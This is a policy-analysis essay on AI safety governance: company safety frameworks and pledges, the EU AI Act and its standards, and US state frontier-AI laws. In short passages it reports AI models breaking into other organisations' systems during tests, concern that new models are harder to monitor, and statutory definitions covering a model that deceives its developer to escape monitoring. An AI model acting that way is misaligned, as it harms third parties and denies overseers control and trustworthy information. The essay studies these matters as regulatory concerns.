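The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than formal pledges. Its summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside researchers and governance experts judged evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, and five companies also answered a survey. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

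Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety was the weakest area, with no grade above D+.

The institute campaigns for stronger regulation of AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the previous edition's weak results on a lack of regulation. One of the 37 indicators gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers did the grading, but the institute chose both the reviewers and the questions.

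Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about some business uses, but it doesn't address the concern about users who remove safeguards or explain why Mistral had not published a framework.

The letter grades therefore reflect the judgement of a fairly worried panel. The index's findings about what companies wrote and later changed deserve more weight because anyone can check them against the documents.

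### A review of the frameworks alone

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the standard is deliberately high. They gave more credit for firm commitments than for phrases such as "may consider", but they didn't measure whether companies keep their commitments.

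The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. The table compares these results with the other two assessments.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety index, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Published framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
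|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google as a whole) | C | 20% |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | 21% |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D− | None published |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D− | None published |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | None published |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | None published |

All three assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but the assessments are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks section of the index, although the institute's own panel did the scoring. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's review with 24%.

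SaferAI's review and the index differ most clearly on Meta, which came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in the review and well behind it in the index. Meta's framework describes in more detail how a catastrophe might happen, while the wording of Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The index also considers research, testing and past conduct, where Meta did worse, so the company with the better framework is not necessarily the safer one.

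xAI shows how far a document and a company's conduct can diverge. According to Stelling and colleagues, it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests and limits, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, released the following month, left the thresholds out.

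Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap was widest for governance, where copying the best practices would earn a company 75% and the median company scored 20%. AI companies have tried different rules, as supporters of bottom-up governance would hope, but they have been slow to copy one another, even on practices that require no scientific advance, such as appointing a risk officer.

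### Why companies weakened their pledges to pause

The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Such pledges had been common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine frameworks with conditions for halting a model's release and eight with conditions for halting development. The index's reviewers say OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled its earlier commitment.

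Anthropic's change to its policy is the best documented. The original policy set required safeguards for each level of model capability and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights against theft by governments, once a requirement for more capable models, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

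Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials end after more powerful models have come out.
- **Politics.** Governments have acted slowly on safety and now put more emphasis on competitiveness.
- **Cost.** The strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

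An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down by itself without regulation.

This explanation fits the theory of spillovers, since a company that pauses bears the whole loss while everyone shares any gain in safety. But that was also true when the companies made their pledges, and Anthropic had allowed for it. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy had a footnote letting the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge was always weaker than it looked, and Anthropic did little to correct people who thought it was binding.

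Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that an honest statement is better than a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a very costly pause.

The criticisms of Anthropic are also persuasive. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. It could also have promised to maintain a minimum level of safety staffing, or to require board approval before releasing highly capable models. Neither promise would be very burdensome or depend on what rivals do.

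Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. These reports give outsiders more information than most companies provide. But Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must bring in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances.

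Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Legislatures are unlikely to revise a statute that often, so company frameworks have a clear advantage in speed. But they provide little accountability, because a company can lower its standards as quickly as it raises them, and the people at risk have no vote on the changes.

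By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three attached conditions, and according to the Future of Life Institute, a pause would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms others could verify. Companies would find it very hard to enforce such an agreement without governments.

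### What voluntary practice produced

The voluntary system has nevertheless changed how companies work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic says its own policy led it to build better filters against such misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. These safeguards cost money, so they are better evidence of self-restraint than a published document.

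Outside testing has also grown, though its quality varies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine their models. However, the index's reviewers found almost no fully independent checks of companies' safety evaluations, and some developers pay their testers. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it, an order that protects customers better than it protects anyone from an accident inside the company.

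California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all call for leading developers to have a safety framework. Williams and Freund describe companies' earlier voluntary frameworks as a foundation for these rules. Companies had already shown that such frameworks were practical, much as engineers had working TCP/IP software before the Defense Department ordered its contractors to switch to it.

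#### The effect of approaching deadlines

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, according to the index. The timing suggests that legal pressure helped, but models also became much more capable over the same period, which gave companies more risks to write about. The law also can't explain why frameworks exist at all, since Anthropic's first one came two years before California's statute.

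Mistral is a partial counterexample. It is based in the EU but had not published a framework when evidence collection for the index ended. The EU's code asks companies to give their frameworks to regulators, so Mistral may have one that the public hasn't seen.

Legal pressure may also have encouraged companies to promise less. California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them for breaking their own rules, so an ambitious promise is legally riskier than a vague one. That could help explain why frameworks became longer while pledges to pause became weaker, although Anthropic did not give it as a reason. Setting legal minimums for the content of frameworks would reduce the temptation to be vague, but legislators would then have to decide which safeguards are enough, which the companies' own tests often can't show.

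## How the EU AI Act has worked in practice

EU legislators also had to decide which safeguards are enough, and for a far wider range of AI systems. They mostly set broad goals, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy", and relied on private standards bodies to work out what those goals require. The standards came late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that depended on them most. Other parts of the AI Act already apply, and the AI Office, which regulates general-purpose models for the European Commission, has begun questioning companies.

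### What the Act regulates

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The table shows the main groups of rules after the 2026 amendment.

| Rules | Examples | Start date |
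|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Technical documentation; a copyright policy; risk management for the most capable models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Transparency | Telling people that they are talking to an AI system; marking AI-generated images | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking | December 2027 |
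| High-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover | Robot-assisted surgery | August 2028 |

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce severe risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Most other AI software, such as a spam filter, has no new duties. As written, the Act therefore adjusts its requirements to different cases fairly well.

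### A hiring tool under the Act

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the amended text, which a law firm has marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), compliance takes roughly six steps:

1. The company works out which rules apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as high-risk. The law exempts tools that do only a narrow task, such as converting CVs to a common format, but not tools that profile people, so a ranking tool is unlikely to qualify.
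2. The company designs the tool to meet technical requirements on risk management, training data, automatic logs, instructions for employers, human oversight, accuracy and security.
3. It sets up a quality management system, which assigns responsibility for meeting these requirements and correcting problems.
4. It checks its own compliance, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on many European products, and registers the tool in an EU database. Hiring tools don't need an outside auditor's approval.
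5. The employer assigns a trained person to oversee the tool, keeps its logs for at least six months, and tells workers and applicants about it. A public employer must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.
6. The company monitors the tool after selling it and reports serious incidents. Breaking the rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

New York City's hiring law requires an independent bias audit. The AI Act covers much more than bias, but it depends more on the provider's honesty.

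The second step is the hardest because the law's wording is so vague. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative". If only 20% of past applicants for engineering jobs were women, a dataset that matches those applicants may contain too few women for the tool to judge them accurately. A dataset that is half women would not match the actual applicants. The Act doesn't specify which is better, or how large a gap in error rates between men and women is acceptable.

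### Delegation to the standards bodies

European product law has left technical details to standards bodies since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements", and the European Commission asks recognised private organisations to turn them into harmonised standards. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it checks each finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Commission officials attend the drafting meetings but can't vote or rewrite the technical content.

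A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case, as the European Commission notes in its guidance on standards. A company can comply without a standard, but it must then work out for itself what evidence would satisfy a regulator.

For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- data quality
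- logging
- information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, meaning the procedure for checking compliance

Engineers can usually agree on how to test a lift's brakes, but how far a hiring tool may disadvantage older applicants is partly a political question. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law might seem "a new challenge" for standards writers. Delegating standards to a private committee makes good use of technical knowledge, but it also gives the committee some decisions that people would normally expect elected politicians to make.

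#### Missed deadlines and a shorter procedure

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act's text was final, the Commission sent its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards. They missed the first deadline, April 2025. A revised request in June 2025 gave them until August, and they missed that too.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures they called exceptional. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already involved would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, where national members and others comment, the organisations would publish it without the usual final vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

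Critics objected that the shortcut sacrificed consensus for speed. CEN-CENELEC replied that working groups would still see every draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. But under this procedure, a national body could support a draft overall while pointing out a serious flaw, and the standard could still be published with that flaw. This is more worrying for a harmonised standard than an ordinary one, because companies that follow the flawed text may gain a legal advantage.

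The first of the requested standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. The company in Lyon can therefore use it to show that it meets the Act's quality management requirement, the third of the six steps. It had no such standard for the second step, because the others were still under development in October.

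The Commission could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as it stood because the standard's goals and definitions differ from the Act's. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new European standard as applying to every sector. The new standard should therefore stay useful as AI changes, but it gives little guidance on what makes a particular hiring tool fair.

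EN 18286 took 1,147 days from the Commission's request to adoption, about as long as the median IETF document in 2020, so the European committee was not unusually slow for an open technical body. But nine areas still had no cited standard, and a late IETF document rarely delays a law.

#### Complaints about industry's influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

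The Commission replied that it held no documents showing who the experts worked for. It had told the group earlier that consumer, trade union, children's rights and equality organisations were taking part, in greater numbers than in other work on product safety standards. Their participation is evidence that they had access, but not that they had equal influence.

The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness from the standards bodies. The outcome doesn't settle whether industry dominates the committee. Outsiders can't properly test that claim while the experts' affiliations are private, which is a good reason to publish them.

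Elected institutions have some control over the resulting standards. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. But this works only if someone outside the committee has the expertise to notice a problem.

### The 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was signed on 8 July. (The Parliament's research note gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with the official text.) The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply to hiring tools.

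#### The new deadlines

The amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation's preamble are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and the bodies that check compliance.

The Commission wanted the duties to begin once standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Tying the start date to the standards would have guaranteed companies some guidance. But it would also have let a slow committee delay the law, and given companies that disliked the law a reason to prolong the committee's discussions. Fixed dates avoid that problem, although the rules may again take effect before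 the standards are ready.

The delay may also have a lasting effect, because systems put on the market before the new dates are generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting those rules, though it may lose the exemption sooner if it often updates the software.

#### New prohibitions and other changes

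The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It applies to providers that intend their systems for this purpose, and to providers that lack reasonable safeguards against such output when it is foreseeable and reproducible. Someone who uses a general image generator for lawful purposes does not break the law, even if the provider's safeguards are weak.

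Legislators completed this fairly precise rule within eight months of the Commission's proposal. It distinguishes between providers and users, and between deliberate misuse and accidents. It requires safeguards that reflect the state of the art rather than a particular technical method. Providers may find it hard to know exactly which safeguards are enough, but the wording is less likely to become obsolete.

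Several other changes responded to what companies had reported about applying the law. Firms now only have to take measures that help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it sufficiently. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler quality management system. The EUR-Lex text also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities keep control in areas such as policing, border management and finance, where they have more relevant knowledge.

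Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU only gained time. This is a fair description of the high-risk rules, whose main requirements remain, but less so of the new ban and the AI Office's wider powers.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU used a much faster procedure for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of a code of practice, with comments from around a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. They started in autumn 2024 and published the code on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

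The procedure was probably faster mainly because the experts could decide on the wording after hearing everyone's views, without needing the participants to agree. The code also leaves much open to interpretation. One commitment is for developers of the riskiest models to make particular people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. In October 2026 the European Commission published a separate report on how to interpret that commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which includes a detailed checklist. The commitment could still be useful, since most of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored zero on internal audit.

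Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code within weeks. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Signatories can use the code to show how they comply, while Meta, which didn't sign, must show this another way. Unlike a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the code doesn't create a presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

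The code is a form of co-regulation. Because the underlying law is binding, the code avoids the main weakness of the White House commitments and the Seoul pledge.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, had launched a tool for whistleblowers, and could interview company staff during investigations.

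It took its first regulatory step that month by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reported that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

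An open letter described in the same Future of Life Institute newsletter urged the EU to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. It also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and called for the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. The signatories campaign for strong regulation, but their criticism seems right, because questionnaires mainly reveal what a company already knows and is willing to write down.

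Starting with questions fits Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, in which a regulator tries persuasion before punishment. Four months is too short to judge whether the AI Office will go further. A better test will be how the office responds when a company gives a false or incomplete answer, or refuses access to a model the office wants to examine.

### Why the high-risk rules were late

#### Slow legislation

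The high-risk rules will start to apply more than six years after the Commission proposed them, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. Both facts support the view that AI changes too quickly for statutes to keep up.

The legislature did not cause the delay to the high-risk rules in 2025 and 2026. It had finished its text in 2024, and the prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule. It then took about eight months to amend the Act and postpone the high-risk rules, less time than the standards bodies needed to finish any of the requested standards. This speed may not be typical, because postponing a deadline is easier than writing a new law, but it shows that legislators can revise a statute quickly when a deadline forces them to.

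#### Slow consensus

The missed deadlines are direct evidence against the standards bodies. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, calls the committee one of the largest and most diverse in memory and lists similar delays under other EU laws. The revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade, and OSI's committees had similar trouble.

However, the Commission set the standards bodies a very demanding timetable. It asked for the standards before the Act was final, and when the first deadline passed, its revised request allowed only about two more months. The standards bodies were also not responsible for many governments' delays in setting up national authorities, which the Commission cited in its proposal as another threat to the Act's implementation.

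#### Missing science

Smith also argues that the Commission requested standards in areas with no established state of the art. This has some support, since the work on quality management, where companies have decades of experience from other industries, finished first. Standards for accuracy and robustness depend on harder technical questions, such as how to predict the errors a system will make with people who differ from those in its test data.

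But missing science can't fully explain the delay. The standard on logging was also late, though engineers have long known how to make software keep logs. Some of the delay must have come from the committee's procedure, its limited resources, or the need to make ten related standards consistent.

#### Which explanation fits best

Slow consensus and missing science explain the delay better than slow legislation does, though nobody can measure how much each contributed. Legislators still made an important mistake by fixing a start date before anyone had shown that the standards could be ready in time. A law on AI could instead start with duties that companies already know how to meet, such as keeping logs and reporting incidents, and add accuracy requirements as measurement methods improve.

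If standards arrive late, the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which give companies the same presumption of compliance. This would have been faster only if the Commission's experts knew what to put in them. They probably did for logging, so the Commission might have been able to start some of the high-risk rules on time instead of postponing them all.

### Costs and results so far

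*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that compliance will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. The burden is much heavier for smaller companies. At the upper figure, a provider that sells its hiring tool to 500 employers would need to recover about €81 from each, while one with five customers would need to recover €8,080 from each.

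Actual costs could be higher, especially for companies that must pay lawyers to interpret requirements without a standard. According to the amending regulation, the delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. A per-system estimate also omits products that companies decide not to launch and the benefits to people whom a safer system treats fairly, so it can't show whether the Act is worth its cost.

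The clearest results so far concern general-purpose models. Officials quoted by Euronext said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their security incidents before making them public. The companies might have done so anyway, but the Act gave them a legal reason to. Developers' safety frameworks have also become fuller, probably partly because of the Act's deadlines and American laws.

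The Commission's access to models has been less certain. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to provide access to its Claude Mythos model. A Commission spokesman said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office had its powers.

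The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but their effect is hard to measure because companies rarely announce that they have abandoned plans for a banned system. The rules for high-risk systems, which legislators agreed in 2024, have no results to measure because they do not yet apply. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant in December 2026, the applicant can rely on European anti-discrimination and data protection laws, but the Act's high-risk rules will not apply for at least another year.

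## State laws and federal preemption in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. State legislatures have passed binding AI laws, and since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have tried to replace many of them with a single national rule. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption.

The states are a good test of polycentric governance. Each legislature can act without the others' consent, its statutes bind companies that do business in the state, and courts can settle conflicts between state and federal law.

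### Three laws for frontier developers

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious AI safety bill, and asked a group of experts for recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill that followed, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented it as a blueprint for other states.

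New York and Illinois followed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

All three laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents.

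The laws target catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

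The table shows the main differences. It draws on the two statutes, the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and a KPMG summary (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
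| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Who can fill in the details | The legislature, on officials' advice | The Department of Financial Services | No explicit power for the agency |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

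### What the states copied and what they changed

The three laws share much of their text. All of them use almost identical words to let developers redact trade secrets from published documents (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). California's legislature declared that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and New York's used the same phrase.

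New York deliberately aligned its act with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The rewritten act replaced New York's own test for a large developer, which depended on computing power, with one based on revenue.

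States have also changed the template. New York legislators removed independent audits from the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois then required audits. Under its law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

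So far, the states have learned more about which laws can pass than about which ones work. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than three months when Hochul signed New York's rewritten RAISE Act, and for about six months when Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315. That was too soon for either legislature to know whether SB 53 had made any model safer.

Copying can also spread mistakes. Under all three laws, the theft of model weights or a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can be reportable without causing harm, but only if it happens outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These definitions would probably not have required reports when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during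 tests in 2026, unless the models had also deceived their developers in this way.

It soon became clear that developers can comply with California's SB 53 without saying much about their safety practices. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock points out that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. New York's requirement that developers describe their practices "in detail" might help, but Illinois left those words out of its law.

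### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of AI systems involved in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law before it took effect.

xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original law. No court had ruled on either suit when Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on 14 May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The new law relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", whereas Bullock calls it less onerous and friendlier to business.

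Colorado's legislators revised their statute quickly, but without any evidence of how the first version worked in practice. The lawsuits may have influenced them, though the earlier postponement suggests that they already had doubts. No court ruled, so the episode did not settle how far the Constitution limits state laws of this kind.

### Utah's supervised pilots

Utah has approached AI in medicine through small trials. In October 2026 it began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in stages:

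1. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions.
2. Up to the 500th prescription, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications if a doctor had previously judged that the patient needed the drug.

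A public authority set these binding conditions, yet they fit one use of AI more closely than most voluntary codes do. They also draw on doctors' knowledge and let the state learn before many patients are at risk. A central authority can therefore write nuanced rules when it starts with a narrow case.

The method is better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If the AI made a serious error in one of every 100 prescriptions, the first 500 would almost certainly include at least one. If it made one in every 1,000, the first 500 would have about a 61% chance of including none. Missing such an error may be acceptable for acne cream, but the method would be a poor way to discover whether a frontier model could help someone cause a pandemic. Pilots also take staff time, so a state could not easily supervise thousands of AI products this way.

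### Attempts at one national rule

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

#### The executive order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

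Butler's objection holds for the order itself. The task force must still persuade a court that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and the threat to funding only gives states a reason to change their laws themselves. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC argued that the FTC had no authority to do this either. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still considered it unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

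The order did not stop New York from completing its law or Illinois from passing one. It may have discouraged other states, but bills fail for many reasons, so its effect is hard to measure.

#### The House bills

A group in the House of Representatives, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) shows that the draft's rules for frontier developers closely followed the state laws. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, as in California. A federally licensed private organisation would check every six months whether they were complying and had adequate safeguards.

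In return, the draft would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explained that states could still regulate how people sell and use AI. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules.

Supporters and critics disagreed about how many state laws the draft would displace. Besides the three frontier laws, Trahan's office listed a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks as laws it would displace. Bullock expected courts to go further, because a rule about selling a product can work as a rule about making it. The Supreme Court used that reasoning in 2012 to strike down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs, which in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same logic, Bullock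 thought the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's SB 189 and might preempt some laws protecting children from chatbots.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would preempt state laws on transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. It explicitly preserves general laws, rules for those who use AI, and protections for minors. This largely answers the complaint that the June draft would displace laws on subjects it did not regulate.

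#### Anthropic's bill and the proposals since the election

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

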